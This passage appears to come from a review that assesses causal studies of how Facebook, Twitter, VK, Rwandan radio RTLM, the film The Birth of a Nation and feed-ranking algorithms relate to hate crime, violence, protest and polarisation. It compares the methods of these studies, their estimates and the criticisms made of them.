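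This doesn't yet show that Facebook caused attacks. Attacks may have prompted the posts, or places with many AfD page users may have had more people who reacted violently to the news, wherever they heard it. The researchers therefore add a term for outages, λ · O(m,w) · U(m) · P(w), where O(m,w) is 1 if municipality m had a severe internet outage in week w and 0 otherwise. During an outage, the link between posts and attacks becomes β + λ. If people were reading the posts on Facebook and acting on them, λ should be close to −β.

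During internet outages, attacks were about 70% below average and no longer rose with the number of posts. People in the affected places also wrote fewer posts and comments on the AfD's Facebook page, so they had not all switched to their phones. The researchers found a similar pattern during eight nationwide Facebook outages, when the rest of the internet still worked. This makes it less likely that attacks fell because potential attackers were cut off from something else online or were busy trying to fix their connection.

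The internet-outage result rests on very few attacks. Only 313 of the roughly 480,000 combinations of municipality and week had a severe outage. At the average rate, those 313 would have had about two attacks, so the estimate depends on whether a couple of attacks happened. Müller and Schwarz checked for coincidence by assigning 313 fake outages at random, 500 times. The real outages produced a stronger result than 97% of the fake sets. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

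The researchers think Facebook spreads hostility that has other sources, and they don't claim that it produces attacks "out of thin air". Some of their other results fit this view. AfD page posts about Muslims or the European Union did not predict attacks on refugees. The link was also weaker in weeks when the European football championship, the Brexit vote or Donald Trump's election competed for Germans' attention.

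### From the 2018 draft to the published article

Müller and Schwarz first posted the paper online in December 2017. By May 2018, its abstract stated that outages "fully undo" the correlation between social media and hate crime (Müller and Schwarz, 2018). The draft became famous in August 2018, when The New York Times published *Facebook Fueled Anti-Refugee Attacks in Germany, New Research Suggests*. The reporters had visited Altena, a small town where a trainee firefighter tried to burn down a refugee home, and they called the paper a "landmark study".

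The most quoted number was that attacks rose by about 50% wherever Facebook use per person was one standard deviation above the national average. The New Republic's *A new study links Facebook use to racial violence* repeated this number and said the researchers had also found something about Facebook's algorithms, but their regressions include no measure of how Facebook ranked posts.

Critics responded within days. Nieman Lab (2018) questioned whether the newspaper had reported the paper's findings accurately. Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* (2018) doubted that the paper could support such bold claims, and considered the data on attacks fairly thorough but the Facebook data "a lot less solid". The Verge Today listed the complaints, including that the paper had not been peer-reviewed. Fortune (2018) described strong correlations between anti-refugee posts on the AfD's page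 and offline incidents, a weaker claim than the newspaper's.

The regression behind the 2019 draft's lower figure of 35% shows that attacks increase more in towns with more Facebook use when the national debate intensifies. It can't show that those towns have more attacks in general, because the constant a(m) removes all permanent differences between municipalities. The 35% also compares weeks in which the number of posts differs by two standard deviations. For a rise of one standard deviation, it would be about 17%.

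The published version is Müller and Schwarz (2021), in the Journal of the European Economic Association. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) summarises its finding that one standard deviation more AfD page users per resident was associated with a 10% higher probability of an incident in a given week. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones because it measures the chance of any incident, not the rate of attacks per refugee. But Müller and Schwarz now use 10% as their benchmark, and it is much less dramatic than the 50% that made headlines.

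The published abstract drops the claim that outages "fully undo" the correlation. It says that the researchers use the timing of outages, and that social media "can act as a propagation mechanism" for violent crime. It adds the finding that right-wing posts had narrower and more loaded content than news reports.

Even the 2018 draft implied that most of the violence had other causes. According to The National, the draft estimated that halving anti-refugee sentiment on social media would reduce violent incidents by one-eighth.

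### Twitter and anti-Muslim hate crime

Outages last days, so they can't show the effects of using a platform for years. To study those effects, researchers need places where people took up a platform for accidental reasons. Müller and Schwarz (2023), in *From Hashtag to Hate Crime*, found such places through South by Southwest, a festival of music, film and technology in Austin, Texas. Twitter was still tiny in March 2007, when the number of daily tweets tripled during the festival. People who joined that month kept using Twitter after they went home, and their home counties still had more Twitter users years later.

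In the last draft before publication, Müller and Schwarz (2022) describe how they turned this into an instrumental variable. They collected the home towns of Twitter users who followed the festival's account, and counted those who joined in March 2007 separately from those who had joined earlier. If two counties had the same number of festival fans, the one where more of them joined that month got a head start on Twitter. It is hard to see why the month in which fans joined would affect local hostility to Muslims nine years later.

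The researchers use the March 2007 sign-ups to predict each county's later Twitter use, then compare the predicted use with the change in hate crimes. Anti-Muslim hate crimes roughly doubled in the United States after the 2016 presidential primaries. Counties with one standard deviation more Twitter use had a 32% larger increase. The pattern for crimes against Hispanics, whom Trump also often attacked, was similar but slightly weaker.

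The instrument would fail if counties with many March 2007 sign-ups differed in some other way that affected hate crime once Trump ran for president. Müller and Schwarz report that hate crimes in these counties followed the same trend as elsewhere until his campaign. They also find no increase in counties where festival fans had joined Twitter before the festival. An increase there would have suggested that the places where such fans live were different to begin with. These are good checks, but the estimate applies to the kind of county where a technology festival could affect Twitter use, and the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

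Müller and Schwarz also studied Trump's own tweets. His tweets about Islam-related topics predicted more anti-Muslim hate crimes over the next few days, but only after his campaign began. A terrorist attack might cause both the tweets and the crimes, so the researchers looked at days when Trump played golf, which changed his tweets for unrelated reasons. He played on more than 90 days in 2017. On those days he tweeted about as often as usual, but more about Muslims and less about policy. The additional tweets about Muslims also predicted more hate crimes.

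The tweets also predicted more mentions of Muslims on cable news, particularly on Fox News. This makes it harder to attribute the attacks to Twitter, because someone who attacked a Muslim after one of these tweets may have heard about it on television. The spikes in hate crime occurred in counties with more Twitter users, which suggests that the platform mattered. But a president's words would have received attention on any medium, so the golf result is better evidence about the influence of the speaker and the content than about Twitter's design.

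### VK in Russia

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues used a related method in a 2019 study of VK (VKontakte), Russia's most popular social network. Müller and Schwarz explain that the method relies on differences in VK use that arose from connections to the site's founder, Pavel Durov. Durov started VK after studying at Saint Petersburg State University, and its first users included his fellow students, who invited friends from home. VK use therefore started earlier in cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years than in cities that sent them slightly earlier or later.

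More VK use led to more ethnic hate crimes, but only in cities where nationalism had been strong beforehand. The effect was larger for crimes with several perpetrators. VK probably helped people who were already hostile find each other. If it had turned tolerant people into attackers, we would expect an effect in tolerant cities, which had the most people left to convert. Müller and Schwarz likewise found that Twitter had a stronger effect in US counties where hate crimes had been more frequent before Trump's rise.

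### The attack on the US Capitol

Müller, Schwarz and Shen (2026), in *Social Media vs. Democracy*, study the attack of 6 January 2021, when Trump supporters stormed the Capitol in Washington while Congress was confirming his election defeat. Using differences in Twitter use that they regard as accidental, they find that greater exposure to social media predicted participation in the attack, donations to anti-democratic causes, belief that the election was fraudulent and support for the rioters. When Trump tweeted doubts about the election, Twitter activity under the slogan "Stop the Steal" jumped, as did donations to Trump from counties with many Twitter users.

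Twitter banned Trump two days after the riot. His supporters then posted fewer toxic political messages and fewer "Stop the Steal" messages, but the researchers found little change in what people privately believed about the election or in how much they donated. Some supporters may have posted less because the riot embarrassed them or because they feared prosecution, so the study can't show that the ban alone caused the drop.

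The violence on 6 January also depended on a politician who called his supporters to Washington. As in Myanmar, where the army ran its own propaganda pages, a powerful organiser was using the platform. Twitter may still have contributed a lot, but the study is not evidence of the platform's effect when nobody powerful is exploiting it.

### Germany's law on removing hateful posts

On 30 June 2017 the German parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, which took effect that October. Under the law, large platforms faced fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful content within 24 hours of a user's report. Researchers can use the law to study a change in content while access to the platforms stays the same.

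Jiménez Durán and colleagues first checked that the law had changed what people saw. They collected tweets about refugees and scored them with Google software that estimates how many readers would find a text offensive. Toxicity fell by 19% among the quarter of users whose tweets had been most toxic before the law, and by about 5% among AfD followers.

They then used difference-in-differences to compare attacks on refugees in municipalities with more and fewer AfD page users, before and after the law. Attacks fell by an extra 1% for each additional standard deviation of AfD page users. Earlier estimates were similar, at 0.8 percentage points in Schwarz, Jiménez Durán and Mueller (2022), the first version of the paper, and 0.9 in Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2023).

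"1%" may not be the right way to express the effect. The researchers transform the number of attacks to limit the influence of extreme values. On the transformed scale, the effect is a drop of about 0.009, which is 7% or 8% of the pre-law average of 0.12. Reading the drop as 1% treats the scale as a logarithm, which is unreliable when most municipalities have no attacks in most quarters.

The researchers compared Germany as a whole with a weighted average of 21 other countries whose hate crime figures had followed a similar trend before the law. They estimated that NetzDG prevented roughly 250 hate crimes a year.

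Two other changes in Germany might explain the effect. The flow of refugees had slowed, and the AfD entered the national parliament in the election of September 2017, just before the law took effect. Schwarz and colleagues answer that the flow had already slowed in March 2016, a year and a half before the effect appears. If the end of the crisis had calmed the far right, attacks should also have fallen in places with many AfD voters, but attacks there rose relative to other places. The researchers also found no comparable fall in crimes such as theft and drug offences. They concede that nobody can test directly whether attacks would have followed parallel trends without the law.

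Use of the regulated platforms rose by about 8% after the law, relative to other websites and other countries. Attacks therefore fell in the most exposed places while social media use was rising, which suggests that the fall came from a change in content on the platforms rather than from reduced access. The law may also have affected ranking, because platforms could have avoided fines by showing hateful posts to fewer people. The researchers mention this possibility and say they can't separate its effect from the effects of removing posts or of users becoming more careful.

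### Proxies, reporting and shared authorship

Critics of the German study have objected most to its measure of Facebook use. People who comment on the AfD's page are not typical Facebook users, and a town with many of them may just have many extremists. To address this, Müller and Schwarz repeated the analysis with fans of Nutella's German page, one of the most popular in the country. The Verge Today reported the complaint that the page had 32 million followers but the researchers had data on only 21,915 of them.

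The small number of fans matters less than it seems. If the missing fans were missing at random, the measure would be noisy, and this kind of noise usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. The result would be misleading if people who interact with brands in public also tend to live in places with some other source of violence. The internet outages partly address this concern, because an outage doesn't change who lives in a town. Also, once the researchers had accounted for AfD page users, AfD votes did not predict a larger rise in attacks during heated weeks.

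Reporting is a more serious problem in the United States than in Germany. The FBI's figures depend on local police officers, who must find enough evidence of bias before they record a hate crime, and critics call the totals dramatic underestimates. If Twitter made victims more willing to go to the police, or made officers more alert to bias, recorded hate crimes would rise even if violence did not. Müller and Schwarz cite a national survey of crime victims that shows no significant change in how often victims reported hate crimes around the time of Trump's rise. They call this evidence only broadly indicative, and conclude that their results at least partly reflect a real increase in hate crime.

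About three-quarters of the incidents in the NetzDG study come from police data that the German government released in answer to parliamentary questions. The debate about the law probably encouraged victims to report attacks, which would have made the recorded fall smaller than the real one.

Müller and Schwarz co-wrote four of the five studies, so the evidence is less independent than the number of papers suggests, though this is no reason to distrust any of them. The NetzDG study uses the same records of attacks as the first German study and mostly the same measure of AfD page users, so a flaw in the records or the measure would affect both studies. The researchers got nearly identical results for NetzDG when they measured exposure by AfD followers on Twitter instead, and they have made the data behind the published German study available. The VK study, by a different team using data from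 a different country, reaches a compatible conclusion.

None of the five studies isolates the effect of the ranking algorithm. An outage removes the ranked feed, but it also removes groups, comments and messages from friends. The festival and Durov's classmates changed how many people used a platform, and those users got all of its features. NetzDG changed moderation. These data can't show whether Facebook with a purely chronological feed would have led to just as many attacks on refugees or far fewer. Researchers have varied ranking in randomised experiments, but those measure attitudes and behaviour online, not violence.

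### Coordination, norms and beliefs

The studies offer some evidence about how platform use leads to violence, most directly for coordination. If people use social media to find accomplices, it should increase group attacks more than attacks by one person. Bursztyn and colleagues found this pattern in Russia, as did Müller and Schwarz in their published article on Germany. After NetzDG, attacks with several perpetrators fell twice as much as attacks by individuals.

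The NetzDG comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers could determine the number of perpetrators for only 9% of incidents. In this subset, group attacks also seem to have been more common than individual attacks before the law, so the law may have reduced both by a similar proportion. Coordination can't explain every hate crime either, since the typical one in the American data has a single perpetrator. That person may have received encouragement online, but didn't need to recruit anyone.

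This kind of encouragement would work through norms, the mechanism Karell favours. NetzDG could have weakened the encouragement, because deleting hateful comments makes hostility to refugees look less popular. Jiménez Durán and colleagues list this as one possible reason tweets became less toxic. The aftermath of the Capitol attack is also consistent with an effect through norms, because public statements changed while private beliefs did not.

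But no study in the group measures what attackers thought their neighbours would tolerate, and one result from Russia suggests otherwise. In a national survey, Bursztyn and colleagues asked some people directly about their hostility to other ethnic groups. They questioned others with a method that conceals individual answers, so that respondents had no reason to lie. VK made young and less educated people more hostile, but not more willing to admit it.

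The Russian survey is also the best evidence here that social media changes attitudes towards minorities, but the German evidence goes against it. In a large household survey that questioned the same people in 2016 and 2018, Jiménez Durán and colleagues found that active social media users' attitudes to refugees had not improved more after NetzDG than those of people who didn't use social media. The same was true among AfD supporters. The two findings are easier to reconcile if people learn hostility faster than they unlearn it, in which case removing hateful posts would prevent some attacks without making anyone more tolerant. A survey of ordinary households could also miss a change among the very few people who might set fire to a refugee home.

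Beliefs about facts may be easier to change than attitudes towards a group. In the study of the Capitol attack, Twitter exposure predicted the belief that the election had been stolen, which gave people a reason to act they would not otherwise have had. That belief persisted after Twitter suspended Trump's account. Among the five studies, this result is the closest to what people fear from persuasive AI, though the persuader was a sitting president with more than 80 million followers.

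## Effects of radio, film and internet access on conflict

None of the hate-crime studies could separate the effect of a feed's ranking from the effects of everything else a platform does. Radio and film allow a comparison because they have no ranking. A radio station broadcasts the same programme to everyone in range, and a cinema shows its whole audience the same film. If radio and film also incited violence, ranking algorithms are not necessary to incite it.

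### Radio RTLM in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians from Rwanda's Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The year before, Hutu hardliners had launched Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which quickly became the country's most popular radio station. During the genocide, its presenters called Tutsis cockroaches, demanded their extermination and made clear that the government would not punish the killers. Few people in the countryside could read a newspaper, so radio was most people's only source of news there.

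Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills to estimate how much of the violence the radio station RTLM caused. Hills block FM signals, so one village may receive a station while its neighbour, at the same distance from the transmitter, does not. He used radio engineering software to calculate what share of each village had reception, based on a terrain map and the details of RTLM's two transmitters. He measured participation by counting the people whom local gacaca courts prosecuted after the genocide. Nationwide, the courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 433,000 for killings and assaults outside any organised group. He could match the data for 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages.

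His main regression is, in simplified form:

log H(v) = β · R(v) + γ · X(v) + c + e(v)

H(v) is the number of people prosecuted in village v, and R(v) is the share of the village with reception. X(v) stands for altitude, distance from the transmitter and other characteristics. The constant c is the same for all villages in a commune, the next administrative level up, so the method only compares villages within the same commune. This helps because RTLM's owners probably chose the transmitter sites for political reasons, but they could hardly have chosen in which villages hills blocked the signal.

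A village with full reception had an estimated 62% to 69% more participants than one with none. Few villages had full reception. A more typical difference in coverage, one standard deviation (about 23 percentage points), raised participation by 12% to 13%. The state station, Radio Rwanda, was far less extreme, and its reception had no significant effect. This suggests that the content of the broadcasts mattered, not just access to a radio.

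Militia violence was also higher in villages whose neighbours within 10 kilometres had good reception, even if their own reception was poor. Including these spillovers, Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 participants to RTLM, or 9.9% of the total. This included 29% of participants in militia violence and 6.5% of the others. Spillovers account for roughly three-quarters of the effect on militia violence, so a simple comparison of villages with and without a signal would have missed most of it. This is another reason to be cautious about Tähtinen's finding of no general link between phone coverage and conflict in Myanmar.

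### Objections to the Rwandan estimate

The political scientist Scott Straus had reached a more sceptical conclusion in 2007. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version of that work, he objects to the popular image of a "radio machete" that turned listeners into killers. He surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators, sampled at random from 15 prisons. About 85% of those who answered the question said radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most said someone had recruited them face to face, usually a local official or a group of violent men.

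Straus also notes that most of the killing took place in April, while the most inflammatory broadcasts on record date from mid-May onwards. This timing is only limited evidence against radio's influence on the killing, because the record is incomplete. Only 34 broadcasts survive in the tribunal transcripts he analysed, and only four are known to come from the first month of the genocide. The tribunal also listed about ten cases in which RTLM named a person or place that killers then attacked. Straus points out that even 200 such cases would be a tiny fraction of the total.

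Straus's results are more compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's than they first appear. Straus found that 15% of perpetrators said radio led them to take part, which is broadly consistent with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate that it accounts for 10% of participation, though the two figures measure different things. The perpetrators who said radio had incited them were also more likely to have led the killing and to have committed more of it. Straus thinks RTLM encouraged a small core of extremists, who went from house to house recruiting others. That would produce the spillovers Yanagizawa-Drott found, and most recruits would truthfully say that a neighbour had persuaded them.

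Straus did not change his mind after Yanagizawa-Drott's article appeared. A 2019 reprint of his article, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?*, still calls his evidence a "persuasive refutation" of the belief that radio had widespread, direct effects. His central argument is that broadcasts mattered only in the context of a civil war, a president's assassination and a state that could mobilise people in every village. A comparison of villages can't disprove this argument, as a commentary in Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* points out, because every village compared was in the same country during the same war.

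Sources also disagree about which of the two transmitters was more powerful. Yanagizawa-Drott lists the one on Mount Muhe at 1,000 watts and the one in the capital, Kigali, at 100 watts. Straus cites a technician who told the tribunal that the Mount Muhe transmitter was the weaker one. Yanagizawa-Drott's figures come from the government's broadcasting agency, but if they are wrong, his map of radio reception is wrong too.

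Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, raises the more basic problem that reception is not the same as listening. Rwandans could carry a radio to a hillside field or listen at a bar in the next village. One militia member listened to a radio on the roof of his shop in the mornings, then told people what he had heard. In the 1991 census, 34% of households owned a radio, yet the map implies that only about 20% of the population had reception.

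Danning, who wrote the article as an employee of a free-speech organisation, then tested whether reception helps to predict violence in villages not used to fit the model. Given two random villages, the full model correctly identified the one with more participants 64.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% without the reception data. Danning takes this as a sign that something is wrong, but such a test might well miss a real effect of this size. If one village has 200 participants and another has 400, a 12% change in either doesn't alter which has more.

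A study by Hollie Nyseth Brehm found no link between RTLM coverage and killing when it compared whole communes. This only weakly contradicts Yanagizawa-Drott's finding, because he avoided comparing communes on the grounds that where the transmitters were placed would bias the result.

Danning's most useful point is that the gacaca courts tried people where they had committed the crime, not where they lived. Militiamen who heard a broadcast at home and drove to the next village to kill someone would therefore appear in that village's figures. Some of the spillover may reflect this travel rather than recruitment. The broadcasts would still have caused the violence, but they would have changed fewer people's minds.

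The evidence that RTLM increased the killing is fairly good, and 10% is a reasonable but rough estimate of the share of participation it caused. Other causes would then account for about 90%, even though the station openly called for genocide with the government's support. Like the comparison of places in Myanmar, the estimate misses any nationwide effect, such as helping the hardliners take control of the state.

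### "The Birth of a Nation" and lynching

*The Birth of a Nation*, a 1915 silent film, portrays Black Americans as predators and the Ku Klux Klan as heroes. It was the first American blockbuster, and about 10 million people saw it in two years. Unlike RTLM's broadcasts, it was made to entertain people and sell tickets. Screenings needed an orchestra and special equipment, so companies took the film from town to town for nearly five years. In a 2023 paper also titled *The Birth of a Nation*, Ang used the different arrival dates to compare counties before and after the film came. He found the dates in thousands of newspaper advertisements for screenings in 621 counties.

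Ang found that lynchings were roughly four times as common as usual in the month after the film reached a county, and that race riots increased by a similar proportion. These estimates rest on very few events. Only 15 of the 621 counties had either a lynching or a race riot in the year after the film arrived. By the standard test, a result at least this strong would occur by chance 6% of the time for lynchings and 30% for riots.

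Ang also assigned the counties false arrival dates for the film 500 times. Only two of these false schedules (0.4%) showed a larger increase in lynchings than the real one, which is much stronger evidence than the standard test gives. For riots, 7.4% of the false schedules showed a larger increase. He found little sign of violence after screenings of *Mickey*, a hugely popular 1918 comedy, so cinema crowds don't seem to explain the violence. The counties where violence followed the film had larger Black populations and more racial violence in their past, which suggests that the film provoked people already inclined to attack.

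The film may have done more damage through the Klan, which had dissolved in the 1870s. A preacher named William Simmons revived it in 1915 and advertised for members next to the film's showtimes. Ang used the presence of a cinema in 1914 as an instrumental variable for whether a county later showed the film. He estimates that, by 1930, a screening had raised a county's chance of having a Klan chapter by more than 60 percentage points.

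Towns that could support a cinema might also have found it easier to support a Klan chapter, even without *The Birth of a Nation*. Ang offers good evidence against this explanation from Kansas, where the governor banned the film and counties with cinemas were no more likely to get a chapter. But Ang also reports that the Klan's membership stagnated until the film's tour ended, and grew quickly only after the Klan created a recruitment department in 1920. The film may have made the Klan attractive, but the Klan still needed recruiters to sign people up.

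Kaestner (2023), in *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"*, is much harsher, calling the analysis "ill-conceived and poorly executed". He argues that historians had already explained the Klan's rapid rise between 1919 and 1924 and its equally rapid fall. The lynching result is best read as suggestive because, with 15 counties, it could have changed if a few events had happened on different dates.

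The same film also seems to have eased the conflict between North and South. *Reconciliation Narratives* (Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues, 2023) found that screenings made public language more patriotic and less divisive, increased military enlistment and brought the former enemies closer together culturally. White Americans were reconciling around a story that made Black Americans the villains. Whether a study finds that a piece of media increases hostility can therefore depend on which groups' hostility it measures.

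### Facebook access and internal conflict around the world

Researchers chose to study RTLM and *The Birth of a Nation* because people already suspected them of causing violence. Studying many countries at once is a better way to learn what generally happens when a population gets a new medium. The working paper *Facebook Causes Protests* (Fergusson and Molina, 2020) does this for Facebook, which opened to the world in English in September 2006 and gradually added other languages. When it added French, for example, it became much easier to use for people in French-speaking countries and regions, whatever was happening in their politics.

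Fergusson and Molina calculated the share of people in each country who spoke a language in which Facebook was available, then compared changes in this share with changes in protest and conflict over nearly 15 years. They estimate that without Facebook, there would have been 14% to 26% fewer protests worldwide. In surveys, people whose language was available on Facebook were about 10% more likely to have taken part in a protest.

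The researchers found that, before Facebook added the languages, protests had followed similar trends in countries with more and fewer speakers of them, and that more protest in a country did not lead to more effort to translate the site into its languages. This is evidence against the possibility that Facebook added languages where people were already restless. Survey respondents also reported directly whether they had taken part in protests, so their answers did not depend on newspapers, which might have noticed more protests because of Facebook.

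While protest increased, violent internal conflict fell substantially. The decrease was larger in countries with a history of conflict and smaller in those with a free press. Fergusson and Molina offer two explanations. People with grievances may have protested instead of fighting, and armed groups may have held back because witnesses could now show the world what they did. The result for press freedom fits the second explanation, since exposure on Facebook adds less where journalists can already report attacks. Better reporting is unlikely to explain the fall, because if Facebook made violence more visible, recorded violence should have risen.

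The increase in protest had no detectable effect on democracy or governance. Access to Facebook also didn't change people's opinions of their government or of democracy, so people can apparently become more politically active without changing their minds. Fergusson and Molina conclude that Facebook increased protest largely by helping people to coordinate and giving them somewhere to speak.

Studies link other technologies to both more and less violence. Danning's review lists three studies that link mobile phone coverage to more violent collective action in Africa, and one that links it to fewer attacks on government and coalition troops in Iraq. One of the African studies also found less collective violence in countries where more people owned radios, though Rwanda alone would suggest the opposite. Access to communication is probably too broad a category to have a single effect on violence.

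### Myanmar's internet shutdown in 2021

If access encourages protest more than violence, removing it should have the opposite effect. Myanmar's army provided a test after it seized power in 2021. Opponents of the coup used Facebook to organise demonstrations and document abuses, and six weeks after the coup the army ordered phone companies to cut off mobile data across the country. Fertig studied the effects in *Technology of liberation or control?*, using estimates of how many people in each township had a good enough signal to use the internet, records of protests and violence, and more than 17 million Facebook posts.

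During the shutdown, daily posts fell by more than half and protests fell by about a quarter. For every additional 10,000 people with internet access in a township, the shutdown reduced protests by a further 8% to 9%. It had no corresponding effect on armed clashes or attacks on civilians.

The army imposed the shutdown because of the protests, so its effects are harder to isolate than those of the accidental Facebook outages in Germany. Fertig's comparison of townships deals with part of this problem, since the order applied everywhere at once. But well-connected townships are mostly urban, and if soldiers were also suppressing protest more harshly in cities at the time, that could account for some of the decline in demonstrations. The apparent lack of change in violence is harder to explain away. Governments usually defend shutdowns as a way to prevent unrest, but this one seems to have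 reduced peaceful demonstrations without reducing violence.

The army later shut down the internet several more times. Facebook activity still fell most in the best-connected places, but protests no longer followed the same pattern. By then the army was arresting growing numbers of people for what they posted, and its supporters had filled Facebook with propaganda and threats. The share of posts about politics had fallen, probably because people were censoring themselves. Facebook was no longer much use for organising protests, so losing it had little effect on them.

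*Technology of Liberation or Control?*, a summary of Fertig's research by Innovations for Poverty Action, also reports that in the long run, places with more internet access had more political violence and more military control. This association doesn't show that access caused either one, since towns matter to both sides in a civil war for reasons other than their phone signal. Still, a few weeks of data are not enough to conclude that access has no connection with violence.

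### Why access can raise or lower violence

RTLM is the clearest case of one-way incitement. A small group controlled the broadcasts, listeners could not answer back on equal terms, and the message was that killing was necessary and safe. RTLM's effect also depended on its audience. Yanagizawa-Drott found a weaker effect where more Hutus had been to primary school, possibly because they could also read newspapers. Danning cites research finding that anti-Semitic radio propaganda in Nazi Germany led to more denunciations of Jews in places with a history of anti-Semitism, but fewer in places without one. The Russian hate-crime results show a similar pattern.

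Better coordination can lead to protest or violence, because it helps people do together whatever they already wanted to do. In Fergusson and Molina's data this was mostly protest. Lynch mobs also need to gather, and Ang thinks the film may have helped existing racists find each other. The effect of better communication therefore depends on which groups in a country were having the most trouble organising.

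Visibility makes violence riskier for people who fear exposure, but it would have done little to restrain killers in Rwanda, where the government encouraged them and RTLM told them so. A state that reads its citizens' messages can prevent an attack, but it can also find dissidents and arrest or kill them. The time people spend on a medium can also affect violence. Ang cites a study in which assaults fell on the day violent films were released, because potential attackers were in the cinema.

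These effects can coexist, so an average over many places may hide the cases people worry about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Facebook arrives in 100 districts. In 90 of them, it prevents one attack a year each because armed groups fear exposure. In the other ten, an organised movement uses it to spread hatred, which leads to five extra attacks a year in each. A study of all 100 districts would correctly find that Facebook reduced violence by 40 attacks a year, even though it caused 50 a year in the ten districts with a hate movement. Fergusson and Molina's results are therefore compatible with the German evidence that social media spread attacks on refugees.

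### What this implies for ranking algorithms

The Rwandan radio station RTLM had no recommender system, yet it spread hatred and violence followed. Its staff chose the most inflammatory material themselves, and people listened because the station was entertaining and seemed well informed. So when hatred spreads on a platform and violence follows, that sequence alone is not evidence that the algorithm was responsible.

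Fergusson and Molina's results also count against the idea that engagement-based ranking reliably makes societies more violent. The people they studied got Facebook as a whole, including whatever ranking it used at the time, and internal conflict fell on average as access spread. Ranking could still have increased violence if other features reduced it by more.

Ranking could still do a lot of damage, even though media can contribute to violence without it. RTLM needed founders, staff and powerful backers, whereas a ranked feed can give an unknown extremist a national audience without anyone at the company deciding to. Radio and film show that people can make very bad choices about what to put in front of an audience, but they provide no evidence on whether software chooses worse.

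## Randomised experiments on social media feeds

Researchers can find out which posts a ranking algorithm promotes by comparing a person's ranked feed with the feed that person would have seen without ranking. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this on Twitter in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets in the feed ranked by Twitter's algorithm and the ten newest tweets from the accounts the user followed, using a browser extension to capture the ranked feed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

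Twitter's algorithm was typical of engagement-based ranking. In April 2023 it predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and spending at least two minutes on a tweet. The tweets it selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 SD), were more partisan (0.24 SD) and contained more hostility towards political opponents (0.24 SD). Among political tweets, the gap in anger was 0.75 SD. The tweets selected by the algorithm also made users feel worse about the other political side, by 0.17 SD.

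Users liked the algorithm's picks slightly better than the chronological tweets overall, but they liked its political picks less, so the algorithm was not simply giving people the politics they wanted. Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each user's tweets by what the user had asked to see more of. The resulting feed contained less anger, but attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The re-sorting mostly removed attacks on the user's own side.

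This is good evidence for one part of Harari's argument, that ranking by engagement moves hostile posts up the feed. The audit may understate the effect, because people follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so it already influences the chronological feed. But users reported their feelings right after reading each tweet, so the audit measured momentary reactions rather than lasting changes in attitude. To measure lasting changes, researchers have to alter people's feeds for days or months.

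### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Academics and Meta worked together on the largest early experiments, around the 2020 US presidential election. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the number of posts that Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither change had a detectable effect on affective polarisation.

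Ranking did change what people saw. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, a review of this literature, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) note that the default feed contained more uncivil and like-minded posts than the chronological one, but less political content and fewer posts from untrustworthy sources. Switching to a chronological feed therefore removed some things that might polarise people and added others, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

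### Moving hostile posts down or up

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran a more precise test in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changing only the posts that seemed likely to polarise people. *Science* published the study in 2025. The researchers worked on X without the company's help, using a browser extension that intercepted each participant's feed before it appeared on the screen. A language model then checked every political post for eight features, including dislike of the other party, support for political violence and refusal to accept facts that favour the other side. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. About one in ten posts in participants' ordinary feeds met this standard.

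The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024. Their feeds were unchanged for the first three days of the ten-day study. For the remaining seven, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. The first treatment reduced the number of hostile posts people saw by 91%, and the second raised it by 23%.

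Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and from −4.79 to −0.17. The direction is fairly well supported, but the true effects could be close to zero or nearly twice as large as the estimates. Piccardi and colleagues equate the estimated effects with three or more years of rising polarisation in the United States, which sounds larger than two points on a 100-point scale but describes the same change.

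A 23% increase had as large an effect as a 91% reduction, which is a little odd. The inserted posts may have been more potent, since the researchers drew them from the 100 most hostile available posts that X had recommended to other people on the participant's own side. This pattern could also be due to chance.

Participants felt angrier and sadder while reading feeds with more hostile posts, but a survey the day after the experiment found no effect on emotions. The survey did find the change in warmth, though nobody checked whether it lasted longer. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers the researchers expected.

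The experiment shows that a ranking algorithm can affect how people feel about the other party. It doesn't show how much X's own algorithm does this, because the researchers compared X's feed with feeds they had designed. In a secondary finding, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This suggests that engagement-based ranking might spread hostility mainly by spreading political posts in general. Milli and colleagues found that ranking made the political tweets in people's feeds much angrier, which is evidence against this. But Twitter's algorithm also counted signals such as how long people lingered on a tweet, so it could promote posts that people never liked or shared.

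### Turning X's algorithm on and off

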